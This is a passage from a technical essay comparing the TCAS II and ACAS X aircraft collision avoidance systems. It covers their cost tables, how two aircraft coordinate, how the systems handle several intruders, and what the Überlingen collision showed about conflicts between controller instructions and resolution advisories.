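People can inspect the penalties and assumptions in ACAS X, which are few enough to discuss in a meeting. People who could never follow the pseudocode of TCAS II can debate whether a reversal should carry a larger penalty than a stronger climb, and whether pilots respond as the model assumes.

Plots of the table are also useful, particularly beside a plot of TCAS II, the older system. Holland and colleagues compared the two systems for two aircraft in level flight, with the intruder at 8,000 ft. TCAS II issued an RA about 26 seconds before the aircraft passed if they were less than 600 ft apart vertically, and the RA was to climb or descend if they were less than 350 ft apart. ACAS X issued RAs in a much smaller area of the plot and mostly later. At a vertical separation of 500 ft, which is normal for some traffic in the United States, TCAS II always alerted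 and ACAS X never did.

A reader can trace the edges of the TCAS II plot to the rules, because 600 ft and 350 ft are the vertical threshold and ALIM for that altitude. The edges of the ACAS X plot are the points where two costs are equal, and they do not correspond to any parameter. Each plot covers only one combination of the two vertical speeds and the RA in force, so even a large collection of plots leaves most of the table unseen.

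The reason behind a single table entry is the hardest thing to recover. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a case in which ownship is 200 ft below a level intruder, climbing at 1,500 ft per minute, with 20 seconds left. In their simplified table, the best-rated action is to descend. Yet the two choices are almost equal under the method TCAS II uses to project a manoeuvre, which puts ownship about 295 ft below the intruder if it descends and 300 ft above if it continues to climb.

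The descent may score better because a climb would take ownship through the intruder's altitude, where an unexpected change by either pilot is more dangerous. The entry doesn't show whether this is the reason, because it contains only one number for each action, and that number combines the results of many possible futures. To find out, an engineer would have to change an assumption, recalculate the table and see whether the answer changed.

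### Rules and tables compared

The argument for ACAS X's table is that designers have to write down their trade-offs, such as the balance between safety and nuisance alerts, where people can see them. In TCAS II, that balance is spread across hundreds of thresholds and exceptions, and nobody can point to where the designers chose it. FAA slides describe the change as a shift of human effort from revising pseudocode to defining how the system should perform, while the computer generates the table.

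The table also gives more information about each decision than a rule does, since a rule shows only whether an intruder passed a test. Costs of 0.8 and 0.1 show that the decision was clear, while costs of 0.021 and 0.020 would show that it was close. This could help an investigator determine whether a small measurement error affected the RA.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) says that ACAS X reduces the number of "confusing and surprising advisories" for pilots. The laboratory developed the system, so this is not an independent judgement. Even if it is correct, pilots may not understand why the system chooses an advisory, though they may not need to if it rarely surprises them.

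One criticism of the table is that its costs are less informative than they look. Castle said that the engineers "play with these relative weights" until the system behaves as they want. A cost chosen this way is partly a means of controlling the system, like a threshold in TCAS II, and not a statement of how bad anyone believes an alert is. If a collision has a cost of 1 and an alert 0.01, for example, it doesn't follow that someone judged 100 alerts to be as bad as one collision.

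Someone can also read the costs without being able to predict their effects. The first version that Holland and colleagues tested issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS II, even though it had a cost for them. In one encounter it reversed the RA ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. Nothing in the list of costs had indicated to the designers that this would happen. They raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further one infinite. Version 7 of TCAS II had the same fault during its development, and its developers fixed it in the same way.

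The two designs seem about equally hard to predict, and engineers need simulations for both. The table makes the system easier to justify, provided that regulators examine the results as well as the stated costs. A single decision is easier to explain with rules, because an expert can trace it to a particular exception.

Better tools could reduce that advantage. If a table takes minutes to calculate, engineers can quickly find out whether an RA would have been different with a slower pilot or a steadier intruder. That would explain the RA, although few people outside the development team could produce or check the explanation. Explanations like this would also be harder to produce for systems that have much larger tables or use a neural network in place of the table.

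### What EUROCONTROL tells pilots and investigators

Pilots do not have to learn any of this to follow an RA. EUROCONTROL's handbook says that pilots are expected to respond to every RA in ACAS Xa as they would in TCAS II, and that the displays will be familiar. The FAA's *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2012) had also said that the procedures would be the same, but that the timing, duration and sequence of alerts would be "similar, but not identical".

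EUROCONTROL describes several differences that a pilot might notice:

- ACAS Xa gives no RA in some encounters where TCAS II would, and gives one in some where TCAS II would not. For example, TCAS II issues no RAs against aircraft that climb or descend at 10,000 ft per minute or more, while ACAS Xa has no such limit.
- Its alerts come within 3 seconds of those from TCAS II on average. They tend to come earlier in dangerous encounters and later in others, but a single encounter can differ in either direction.
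- It has no minimum times between changes. TCAS II waits at least 5 seconds before most reversals and 10 seconds before it weakens an RA, while ACAS Xa changes the RA as soon as the costs call for it.
- It can tell a pilot to cross the intruder's altitude from a greater vertical distance. This makes such RAs more common in certain encounters, especially with fast-climbing military aircraft.
- A pilot who only needs to keep climbing hears "climb, climb" instead of "maintain vertical speed, maintain".

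In tests by Holland and colleagues, TCAS II began with a climb or descent and later weakened it to "level off" more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. ACAS X usually started with the mildest RA that seemed sufficient and strengthened it if necessary, and its rate of strengthening was 6% higher than TCAS II's. A pilot who has learned from TCAS II that RAs usually become milder may therefore be less ready for one that becomes stronger. The tests used a version of ACAS X that was under development in 2013, so the certified system may behave somewhat differently.

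ACAS Xa is deterministic, like TCAS II, and this is the most important assurance for investigators. Its model and its estimates of the state use probabilities, but it makes no random choices in flight. An investigator can therefore reproduce a decision with the right version of the table and enough recorded data to reconstruct the weighted guesses about the state. A radar track of the intruder's most likely path is not enough.

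ACAS Xa reports its RAs to the ground in a message of the same length as TCAS II's, but it assigns the bits differently to give more detail about the type of RA, so anyone decoding the message has to know which system sent it. On rare occasions, an encounter between two equipped aircraft can include two reversals because the first RA is not resolving the conflict. An investigator used to TCAS II might mistake this for a fault.

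The handbook is less reliable on how the logic works. It says that ACAS Xa estimates about 10 million possible future states every second. That figure appears to be the size of the table, since Kochenderfer and colleagues give 10 million as the number of states for which the computer calculates costs in advance. In flight, the system needs only the entries near its weighted guesses. The mistake would not affect how a pilot flies an RA, but it wrongly suggests that the system works out the future from scratch during the encounter.

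In March 2025, European regulators approved ACAS Xa for use. When EUROCONTROL published the handbook a month later, some components still needed approval and it was unclear when manufacturers would have equipment to sell. The handbook's comparison of alert times therefore comes from a simulation based on recorded US radar tracks, not from crews who had flown with the system.

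## Coordinating two aircraft and several threats

The ACAS X table covers an encounter with one intruder that has no collision avoidance system. If the intruder does have one, its pilot may also receive an RA, and two aircraft that both climb can stay on a collision course. If there are several intruders, the best RA for avoiding one may send the aircraft towards another. ACAS X handles both cases by adding steps to the table lookup, and it takes the procedure for two equipped aircraft from TCAS II.

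### How two aircraft avoid choosing the same direction

When a system selects a sense, it sends the other aircraft a restriction. An aircraft about to climb sends "do not climb", which limits the other to downward RAs. Each system still chooses the strength of its own RA, so one crew may hear "climb" while the other, if already climbing, hears only "level off".

Katz and colleagues describe this as a leader-follower scheme. The leader, which is the aircraft with the lower Mode S address (a 24-bit number that identifies its transponder), chooses first, and the follower picks a compatible RA. The address matters less in EUROCONTROL's more detailed account. The two systems usually detect the threat at slightly different moments, so the first to alert sets the sense and the other complies. If both alert at once and choose the same sense, the aircraft with the lower address keeps its RA and the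 other reverses. The aircraft with the lower address also normally controls any later reversal.

Collision risk is lower when the leader must respect an earlier RA from the follower. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes a simulated encounter in which the follower alerted 2 seconds before the leader. When the leader was free to ignore the follower's RA, it chose the same sense and forced the follower to reverse. Both then reversed again, and they passed 15 ft apart vertically. When the leader had to comply with the earlier RA, they passed 340 ft apart. Across all the simulated encounters, this requirement reduced the risk ratio from 0.0107 to 0.0059.

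If the two airliners' systems alerted almost simultaneously near the Canary Islands, the transponder addresses could have determined which airliner descended. Investigators could check this from the timing of the messages.

EUROCONTROL warns that the word "coordination" misleadingly suggests a negotiation, when each system only announces what it intends to do. The announcements are very reliable. Each system repeats its restriction at least once a second during the RA, and Asmar and Kochenderfer knew of no coordination failure in TCAS service up to 2013. But a restriction shows only what the other system has advised, and the other pilot may not be following that advice.

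### Why the designers did not optimise both aircraft together

In principle, two aircraft could do better by sharing all their measurements and choosing the best pair of manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues explain that this would take more communication and computation, and is difficult when the measurements are very uncertain. It would also not work with the thousands of TCAS II units already in service, which exchange little more than the restrictions.

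*Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) compared simpler alternatives on about 1.3 million simulated encounters. In one, which needed no restriction messages, the follower looked up the best action from the leader's point of view and took the opposite. This guarantees that the first RAs are compatible if both systems have perfect measurements, but with realistic errors the systems can disagree about the situation and send both aircraft the same way.

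| Scheme | Risk ratio with perfect vertical measurements | Risk ratio with realistic errors |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| Opposite action, no messages | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Restriction messages | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Asmar also calculated a table assuming that the intruder had its own system and that its pilot obeyed it. Against such intruders the risk ratio fell slightly, from 0.00185 to 0.00173. Against intruders without a system it rose by 8% if they reported altitude in 25-ft steps and by 25% if they used 100-ft steps. The new table also did worse than the ordinary one when the other pilot responded late or not at all. One crew at Überlingen did not follow its RA, so it would be hard to justify accepting worse performance in such cases for so small a gain.

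The ordinary table is still vulnerable to a pilot who does not respond. When the leader's pilot ignored every RA, the risk ratio for two ACAS X aircraft rose from 0.0019 to 0.027. The follower still had to choose RAs compatible with a manoeuvre the leader's pilot was not flying. In the same test, the risk ratio for two TCAS II aircraft was higher, at 0.058.

Because ACAS X enforces restrictions through very large online costs, the RA the pilot receives may not be the one rated best in the table. An engineer explaining it therefore also needs the messages from the other aircraft. Asmar and Kochenderfer added further online costs after finding failures in simulation. One of these costs blocks reversals for 10 seconds after a conflicting restriction if the aircraft are within 200 ft vertically. In one encounter this increased the separation from 35 ft to 385 ft. Engineers wrote these exceptions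 by hand to correct particular faults, much as they did for TCAS II, so this part of ACAS X has some of the same drawbacks.

### TCAS II and ACAS X in the same encounter

Airlines will replace TCAS II gradually, so for years many encounters will involve one aircraft with TCAS II and one with its replacement. The two systems can work together because they exchange the same kinds of restrictions and break ties in the same way. Neither needs information about how the other chose its RA.

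Both 2013 studies simulated mixed encounters, using different sets of encounters and versions of ACAS X that were still in development:

| Systems on the two aircraft | Risk ratio (Asmar and Kochenderfer) | Risk ratio (Asmar) | Encounters with an alert (Asmar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both TCAS II | 0.0088 | 0.0025 | 50% |
| Mixed, ACAS X has the lower address | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 49% |
| Mixed, TCAS II has the lower address | 0.0029 | 0.0021 | 49% |
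| Both ACAS X | 0.0033 | 0.0019 | 22% |

Mixing the systems did no clear harm in either study, but the benefit is uncertain. In the first study, replacing one TCAS II unit with ACAS X cut the risk by more than half. In the second, it made almost no difference when the ACAS X aircraft had the lower address. Asmar also found that any pair that included ACAS X caused more NMACs between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Two ACAS X aircraft caused these at nearly twice the rate of two TCAS II aircraft. ACAS X made up for this by resolving more of the encounters that were dangerous from the start.

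Crews who still have TCAS II will probably not get many fewer nuisance alerts when other airlines switch to ACAS X. In Asmar's mixed encounters, the TCAS II aircraft alerted about 47% of the time and the ACAS X aircraft about 17%. An airline that switches early would therefore spare mainly its own crews. Because TCAS II often alerts earlier, it will probably set the sense (climb or descend) in many mixed encounters, and ACAS X will have to comply.

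### Why turns are harder to coordinate

Two aircraft that manoeuvre vertically should always take opposite senses. For turns, the right combination depends on how the aircraft are approaching each other:

- **Overtaking:** Both aircraft are heading roughly the same way, so they should turn in opposite directions. If both turn right, they stay close together.
- **Head-on:** Both should turn the same way. If a northbound and a southbound aircraft both turn right, one goes east and the other west. If one turns right and the other left, they both go east or both go west.
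- **Crossing:** The best combination is less clear. A northbound aircraft that meets an eastbound one from its left could turn left to pass behind it, or turn right and fly alongside it. Which is safer depends on their positions and speeds, and on what the other aircraft does.

ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, therefore has a second table for coordinating turns. Its designers calculated it in much the same way as the main table, except that the actions are the messages "do not turn left" and "do not turn right". The leader looks up its own RA and then the message to send. If the other aircraft has TCAS II or ACAS Xa, which issue only vertical RAs, the two aircraft coordinate only vertically.

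This makes the other aircraft harder to predict. A pilot who receives an RA to climb knows that the other system, if it issues an RA at all, should issue a downward one. A remote pilot who receives an RA to turn right can't infer the direction of the other system's RA without knowing the geometry and, in a crossing encounter, what the second table contains.

### Choosing one advisory for several intruders

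Encounters with several threats account for fewer than 1% of RAs, according to EUROCONTROL. Asmar cites an analysis that found 3,803 such encounters in nine months of data, 95% of them involving three aircraft. Most began with two aircraft, and a third arrived later.

TCAS II first selects an RA against each intruder as if the others were absent. If only one intruder requires an RA, TCAS II issues that RA. If several do and the senses agree, it issues the strongest. If the senses differ, further rules either pick one sense for all the intruders or limit both climbing and descending so that the aircraft passes between them. Asmar observed that TCAS II tends to treat two intruders as one larger obstacle and to direct the aircraft above or below both. This works well with two intruders but less well with more.

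ACAS X compares costs where TCAS II compares finished RAs. It looks up every action against each intruder separately, notes the worst result for each action, and selects the action whose worst result is best. Engineers call this utility fusion. In the following example, the values are costs with a minus sign, so the value closest to zero is the best:

| | Climb | Descend | Level off |
|---|---|---|---|
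| Against intruder A | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Against intruder B | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Worst result | −0.8 | −0.7 | **−0.5** |
| Sum | −1.0 | **−0.8** | −0.9 |

Climbing is best against A alone, and descending is best against B alone. The worst-case rule selects "level off" because its worst value, −0.5, is better than the other options' worst values of −0.7 and −0.8. Adding the values would select "descend", which is almost ideal against B but has a poor value against A. TCAS II would select a climb for one intruder and a descent for the other, and would need its further rules to choose between them.

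Asmar and Kochenderfer prefer the worst-case rule because a sum counts some penalties more than once. With two intruders, it would count the alert penalty twice, although the pilot hears only one alert. This could delay an RA when the pilot most needs time.

There is also an argument for adding the costs. If they were small probabilities of collision, their sum would be almost exactly the probability of hitting either intruder. Suppose that levelling off carries a risk of 0.003 from each intruder, while descending carries 0.004 from one and none from the other. The worst-case rule would select levelling off, although its total risk is 0.006, compared with 0.004 for descending.

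The choice between the two methods made little difference in simulations. With two unequipped intruders, the risk ratio was 0.104 for the worst-case rule, 0.103 for the sum and 0.130 for TCAS II. When all three aircraft carried the same system, the ratios were 0.072, 0.073 and 0.084. One reason may be that the tested version of ACAS X combined the costs only for intruders that would have caused an RA on their own. With this filter, which stops a distant aircraft from influencing the choice of advisory, the two methods produced very similar plots.

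Neither method alerts until at least one intruder would have caused an alert by itself, even though a pilot between two aircraft may need more warning. The system still coordinates with one aircraft at a time. A system between two others may send "do not descend" to the one above and "do not climb" to the one below. If it receives both restrictions itself, from two aircraft with lower addresses, it can only level off.

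Levelling off is risky if one of the intruders has no collision avoidance system. In encounters between two equipped aircraft and one unequipped, ACAS X had a slightly lower risk ratio than TCAS II (0.106 against 0.117), but it caused about 40% more new NMACs, meaning those that would not have happened without any system. Often it had issued a "level off" that would have worked if the unequipped aircraft had also received an RA and moved away. The engineers had already added a rule against levelling off within 150 ft vertically of an unequipped intruder, and they named these encounters as an area for improvement.

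### What the pilot can work out from the display

The pilot sees the result on two displays. On the traffic display, an intruder that has caused an RA appears as a red square with its relative altitude in hundreds of feet, and an arrow if it is climbing or descending at more than 500 ft per minute. On a typical vertical speed indicator, red marks the speeds to avoid and green the speeds to fly. With one threat above and another below, red can appear on both sides of the green, and the pilot hears "level off, level off". Neither display shows the restrictions, the transponder addresses or the costs.

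In the example with A and B, a pilot who saw one red square above and one below could guess why the RA was to level off, but could not tell that descending was a close alternative or that a different way of combining the same costs would have selected it. A second threat may also be easy to miss, because some installations do not announce a new TA while an RA against another aircraft is in progress.

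The reason for an RA is harder to guess if it lies in a message from the other aircraft. Suppose an intruder 200 ft below is first to receive an RA, which tells it to climb through ownship's altitude. Ownship's RA must then be downward, and may tell its pilot to descend towards an aircraft that the display shows below. EUROCONTROL says that crossing RAs can make pilots think the system is wrongly directing them towards the other aircraft. An upward arrow beside the intruder would offer a clue, but the display would not show the restriction that ruled out a climb.

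A tie-break can mislead a pilot in another way. The pilot may hear "climb, climb" and, about a second later, "descend, descend NOW". This reversal happens because the two systems chose the same sense and this aircraft had the higher address. The pilot may instead think the first RA was failing, which is how EUROCONTROL explains reversals. The required response is the same in either case, so the misunderstanding does no immediate harm, though it could make the system seem less reliable than it is.

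Pilots also cannot assume that the other crew has received an RA, because in most encounters between two TCAS II aircraft only one crew does. The standard traffic symbols also do not show whether an intruder has a collision avoidance system, although this can change the RA. Asmar and Kochenderfer describe an aircraft caught between two unequipped intruders 170 ft apart vertically, where ACAS X had to keep the pilot descending to get clear. If both intruders had carried a system, the pilot would have seen the same red squares, but ACAS X could have issued an RA to level off, because the upper intruder would have been expected to climb and the lower one to descend.

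## Choosing between the system, the controller and other alarms

An RA may reach the pilots while a controller is giving them an instruction or another alarm is sounding. They have about 5 seconds to respond, which is too little time to decide which to follow, so aviation authorities have set the order of priority in advance. Warnings of a stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or terrain take priority over an RA, and an RA takes priority over a controller's instruction.

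The first part of this order reflects the limits of TCAS II, which does not measure how close the aircraft is to a stall and has no map of the terrain. These dangers therefore have little effect on its RAs.

The reason for the second part is that TCAS II has better information than the controller. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Flash* (2002), a bulletin for pilots and controllers, explains that TCAS II interrogates nearby aircraft every second, while a controller's radar picture updates every 4 to 10 seconds. When an aircraft climbs or descends quickly, the altitude on the controller's screen can be wrong by up to 500 ft. An RA is also compatible with any RA in the other aircraft, whereas a controller's instruction may not be.

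### When a pilot may decline an RA

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) now requires pilots to follow an RA at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA. German investigators recommended very similar rules after the Überlingen collision of 2002. The SKYbrary article *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* gives the investigators' exception as "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the airplane".

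The FAA has allowed a second exception. Its October 2001 guidance let a crew decline an RA if they could ensure separation through "definitive visual acquisition of the aircraft causing the RA", and added that a crew who did so took responsibility for the result. EUROCONTROL is more sceptical of relying on sight, because a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path. In one of the bulletin's cases, the pilot of a BAe 146 could see a Boeing 747 and descended to avoid it, despite an RA to climb. The 747 was also descending, in response to its own RA, but its nose was still pointing up, which made the descent hard to see. The aircraft passed 100 ft apart vertically.

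If a pilot stays level instead of following an RA, the other aircraft's manoeuvre still creates some separation, but a pilot who manoeuvres in the opposite direction cancels it. The bulletin compares two Boeing 737s that received a "climb" RA at their maximum certified altitude. One pilot decided that he could not climb and descended instead, towards an aircraft that was correctly descending. The other climbed only about 100 ft, but even this added to the separation achieved by the crew of the conflicting aircraft.

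Pilots may also doubt an RA because they know they are about to level off. FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL wants them to follow it anyway, and to prevent such RAs by reducing their climb or descent rate to 1,000 ft per minute or less in the last 1,000 ft before their assigned altitude.

### The Japan Airlines near-collision

The order of priority was much less clear on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, nearly collided. EUROCONTROL describes a matching encounter without naming the airline. Both aircraft had clearance to 37,000 ft by mistake. When the controller noticed the conflict, he tried to tell the DC-10 to descend but mixed up the call signs, so the 747's pilot began to descend.

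At the same time, TCAS II told the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10 and kept descending. He was following his airline's procedures, which at the time gave visual manoeuvres precedence over an RA. The DC-10's pilot, who could also see the other aircraft, followed his RA until he saw that the 747 was at his altitude and also descending, then stopped his descent. In the last second the 747's pilot made a violent escape manoeuvre that injured passengers and flight attendants, and his aircraft passed beneath the DC-10 by a reported 10 metres.

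The controller meant the DC-10 to descend, and TCAS II also directed it to descend, but because of the mixed-up call sign, the controller's instruction went to the 747's crew. The danger arose because the 747's crew followed that instruction against their RA, while the DC-10's crew followed their own RA.

### Überlingen, second by second

Seventeen months later the same combination killed 71 people. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying north and a Tupolev Tu-154M flying west with 60 passengers were both at 36,000 ft over southern Germany, under the control of Zurich. The main events come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the findings of the German accident investigation bureau:

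| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TA | TA; the crew already have the Boeing in sight | |
| 21:34:49 | | The instructor orders a descent while the controller is still speaking | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 ft because of crossing traffic |
| 21:34:56 | RA to descend; the pilot responds within 2 seconds | RA to climb, just as the pilot begins to descend | |
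| 21:34:59 | | The copilot points out that TCAS calls for a climb; the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:03 | | The instructor acknowledges | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | RA to descend faster | | |
| 21:35:12 | | The instructor looks to the right | Reports traffic at 2 o'clock, when it is at 10 o'clock |
| 21:35:19 | The crew report a "TCAS descent" | No reaction to the report | Does not hear the report |
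| 21:35:24 | | RA to climb faster; the copilot again points it out | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft | |

The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance technicians had switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres and the visual conflict alert on his screen. He was also handling a delayed Airbus at a second workstation, on another frequency. When he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he considered the problem solved and returned to the Airbus, unaware of either RA.

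The Boeing's captain knew only that TCAS had issued an RA to descend. His copilot was away from his seat at the time and the frequency was busy, so they could not report the manoeuvre for 23 seconds. The Tupolev's crew had followed the Boeing on their display for more than a minute and knew it was at their altitude, but in the dark they could not judge by eye whether it was climbing or descending.

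The crew received opposite instructions from the controller and TCAS within seconds, and the BFU believes they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller's instruction settled an uncertainty that had been growing since they first saw the other aircraft, and when the controller repeated it, they stopped discussing the RA. The instructor who had decided to descend was the airline's chief pilot, and the copilot who questioned the descent had no official duties on that flight.

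### What the manuals told the two crews

The Boeing operator's manual required crews to respond immediately to an RA and prohibited any manoeuvre against it. They could disregard an RA only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and no deviation was necessary. Both pilots had also practised RAs in a simulator.

The Tupolev's manual was inconsistent. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against an RA, but another described visual observation and obedience to controllers as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. A table of responses listed climbing after a "climb" RA as a recommendation. The manufacturer's guide, from which the crew had trained, described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. The guide also instructed pilots to follow an RA without delay, but a reader could easily conclude from the word "backup" that TCAS matters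 only when air traffic control has failed.

The Tupolev's pilots had no simulator practice with TCAS and little experience of airspace that required it. In 2002 the commander had made 12 flights in such airspace and the instructor four.

ICAO's technical annex warned pilots not to manoeuvre against an RA, but its operating procedures preserved pilots' "best judgement and full authority" and did not cover conflicts between an RA and a controller's instruction. The BFU named these unclear and partly contradictory rules as a systemic cause of the accident.

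Pilots outside Russia shared the confusion. Shortly after the accident, Learmount, reporting for Flight International, spoke to pilots from British, Danish and Russian airlines, the Royal Air Force and two European pilots' unions. They said they would probably have obeyed the controller too, although some knew that their procedures required the opposite. None of the airlines he contacted trained crews for an urgent instruction that contradicted an RA. These conversations were not a survey, so they do not show how common the attitude was, but they make it hard to attribute the decision to one airline's manual.

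To understand why a descent was so dangerous, the crew needed to know only that the other aircraft would very likely receive the opposite RA, not how TCAS II chooses a sense. The instructor may not have known this, which the BFU lists among the possible reasons for his decision.

### Ladkin's third aircraft

In *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, Ladkin (2004) asks whether a perfectly rational commander, using only the information available in the cockpit, could have had a good reason to descend. He stresses that he is not describing how the crew actually reasoned.

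Ladkin's argument depends on the controller's mistake about the Boeing's position. The crew could see an aircraft at 10 o'clock, to their left, when the controller told them of traffic at 2 o'clock, to their right. Taken literally, this meant there was a third aircraft that they could not see and that was not on their display. The controller had put the traffic at 36,000 ft and wanted them to descend, so the airspace at that altitude and above seemed closed. A climb might take them into the unseen aircraft, while a descent would take them towards one they could watch and perhaps avoid. Some of the rules in force also gave weight to visual contact. Ladkin concludes that descending could be a rational choice and was consistent with all the rules, once their exceptions are included.

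The mistaken position could have given the instructor a reason to continue descending, but it can't explain why he began. By the BFU's account, the controller gave it at 21:35:12, about 16 seconds after the RA and well after the instructor had decided to descend. The cockpit recording also gives this explanation little support. When the instructor asked where the traffic was, the copilot answered that it was on the left, so the copilot at least seems to have assumed that the controller meant the Boeing.

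An ideal commander might also have doubted that the third aircraft existed. Controllers normally read an aircraft's altitude from its transponder, which TCAS II also uses to detect aircraft. Traffic that the controller knew to be at 36,000 ft should therefore have appeared on the Tupolev's display too. No crew could be expected to work this out in 20 seconds, but Ladkin's argument is about an ideal commander.

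Ladkin's more general argument is stronger, because a controller may know of an aircraft that TCAS II cannot detect, and an RA may send the crew towards it. He adds that researchers had proved the TCAS algorithms correct only for encounters between two aircraft, and he describes a three-aircraft encounter for which he could not determine whether the logic finds a solution. He therefore considered the BFU's proposal to require crews to follow RAs premature and possibly dangerous.

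The BFU replies, in effect, that the pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS, and the figures for Überlingen support this. If both crews had responded in 5 seconds and flown the standard 1,500 ft per minute, each aircraft would have moved about 700 ft vertically by the time their paths crossed. That would have separated them by about 1,400 ft, more than twice the 600 ft that TCAS II aims for at that altitude.

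Ladkin is right that the RA was also a cause of the collision. Without it, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed beneath. He puts the gap at about 600 ft, but the collision altitude implies about 1,100 ft, which strengthens his point. But this shows only that either the RA or the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if everyone had followed it. A general rule has to give one of them priority, and the controller's instruction is the weaker choice because it may come late, reach the wrong crew or be based on old radar data. Encounters with an undetected third aircraft are a reason to keep the exception for safety, though crews can rarely recognise such an encounter in time.

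### Why TCAS II did not reverse the advisories

TCAS II could have corrected the situation by telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, as it was already doing. Both aircraft carried version 7, which allowed such a reversal between equipped aircraft, but the BFU lists four conditions for it:

- at least 9 seconds had passed since the first RA
- at least 4 seconds remained before the predicted collision
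- the new senses would give more separation at the closest point than the old ones, and more than 100 ft
- the aircraft were already more than 100 ft apart in the new direction.

The first two conditions allowed a reversal between about 21:35:05 and 21:35:28, but the last one prevented it. TCAS II had issued the Boeing an RA to descend because it was 25 or 50 ft lower than the Tupolev. The Tupolev then started down slightly before the Boeing and dropped below it, but the Boeing caught up when its crew followed the RA to descend faster. The Tupolev's TCAS computer recorded both altitudes in steps of 128 ft, and the two aircraft were never more than one step apart.

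The designers had added these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots distrust the system. The 100 ft condition suits an encounter in which one aircraft has clearly passed the other vertically. It fails when two aircraft descend together at similar altitudes, which may be when they are in the greatest danger. Ladkin considered this a plain error in the requirements, because the aircraft were closing at 700 knots and matching each other's altitude throughout the descent.

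Reversing the TCAS II instructions could have prevented the collision. At 21:35:10, when TCAS II told the Boeing's crew to descend faster, their aircraft was still at about 35,900 ft. If it had told them to climb instead and they had taken 5 seconds to respond, they would have been back at about 36,000 ft when the paths crossed, some 1,100 ft above the Tupolev. TCAS II would have told the Tupolev's crew to descend, as the controller had.

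This assumes that the Tupolev would have kept descending. At 21:35:02 its pilot had pulled back on the controls for a few seconds, perhaps in response to the RA. If he had gone on to climb, a reversal would have made the Boeing climb too. The logic therefore has to infer which crew is following its RA, as well as track where the aircraft are.

Change proposal CP112E, which became part of version 7.1, added this judgement. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* explains that when both aircraft are equipped, TCAS II now monitors whether its own aircraft is following its RA. If the aircraft keep converging because one crew is not responding correctly, the system can reverse the other crew's RA and give the non-complying crew a compatible one. It can also reverse an RA when an unequipped intruder moves in the same vertical direction as the equipped aircraft. European and American teams tested the change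 in simulation before RTCA adopted the new version in 2008.

### What the controller can see

The Zurich controller repeated his instruction 7 seconds after the RAs because he did not know about them. One crew at Überlingen reported its RA after 23 seconds, and the other never reported one. Under ICAO's rules, once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path and is not responsible for separating it from others until the manoeuvre is over. The controller relies on the pilot's spoken report to know that this has happened.

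TCAS II can transmit its RAs to the ground automatically, but in 2002 no one had activated this function for controllers. The BFU recommended that ICAO develop it, and Ladkin suggested the same. He pointed out that the procedures left the controller with a false picture of the situation at the start of every RA, while the controller could still influence what the crews did.

Another of EUROCONTROL's cases shows how a display could help even when a pilot reports an RA promptly. The pilot of an ATR 72 immediately reported an RA to descend, but the controller again told the approaching Boeing 737 to descend. The 737's pilot obeyed him and ignored an RA to climb. The ATR then received an RA to descend faster, and the faster descent brought it into conflict with a third aircraft below. The controller knew about the ATR's RA but apparently did not infer the 737's, which a display would have shown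 him.

Such a display can update only as fast as the system that feeds it. The radar picture at Zurich updated at 21:35:12 and 21:35:24, which suggests an earlier update at about 21:35:00. If the RAs had appeared then, the controller would have had 3 seconds to notice them before he repeated his instruction. If they had come too late for that update, they would have appeared after he had spoken. They might still have stopped him from turning his attention back to the Airbus, because both aircraft were visible on his second screen.

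He might also have overlooked them. An audible conflict alert sounded in the control room at 21:35:00, and nobody there noticed it. Another alert does not necessarily help a controller who has too much to do.

A more basic objection is that an RA on the controller's screen shows what TCAS has advised, not what the pilot is doing. The Tupolev's entry would have read "climb" while the aircraft descended. A controller who trusted it would have replaced one false picture with another, and one who noticed the contradiction would have had to decide whether to intervene. It would also be unclear who was responsible for separation after the RA appeared but before the pilot reported it. If the controller stopped giving instructions as soon as the RA appeared, a crew who had decided not to follow it could be left without help from either the controller or TCAS.

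These objections do not outweigh the case for showing RAs to controllers, but they are reasons to define what a controller should do with the information. A controller who sees an RA could at least avoid giving vertical instructions to either aircraft, which would have prevented the second "descend" instruction at Überlingen if the display had been quick enough. Only some control centres show RAs. ICAO's procedures still rely on the pilot's report, so a controller who has only seen an RA on the screen remains responsible for separation.

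## Validating the logic before and after it enters service

The version of TCAS II that failed to reverse its RAs at Überlingen had already gone through Lincoln Laboratory's simulations. Simulation is still the main evidence that a collision avoidance system works, because real near-collisions are too rare to measure and too dangerous to stage. It shows how often the logic fails, even if nobody knows why the logic issued a particular RA. This is useful for ACAS X, whose table nobody can read in full, and it raises the question of whether enough testing could make understanding the logic unnecessary.

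### Building an encounter model

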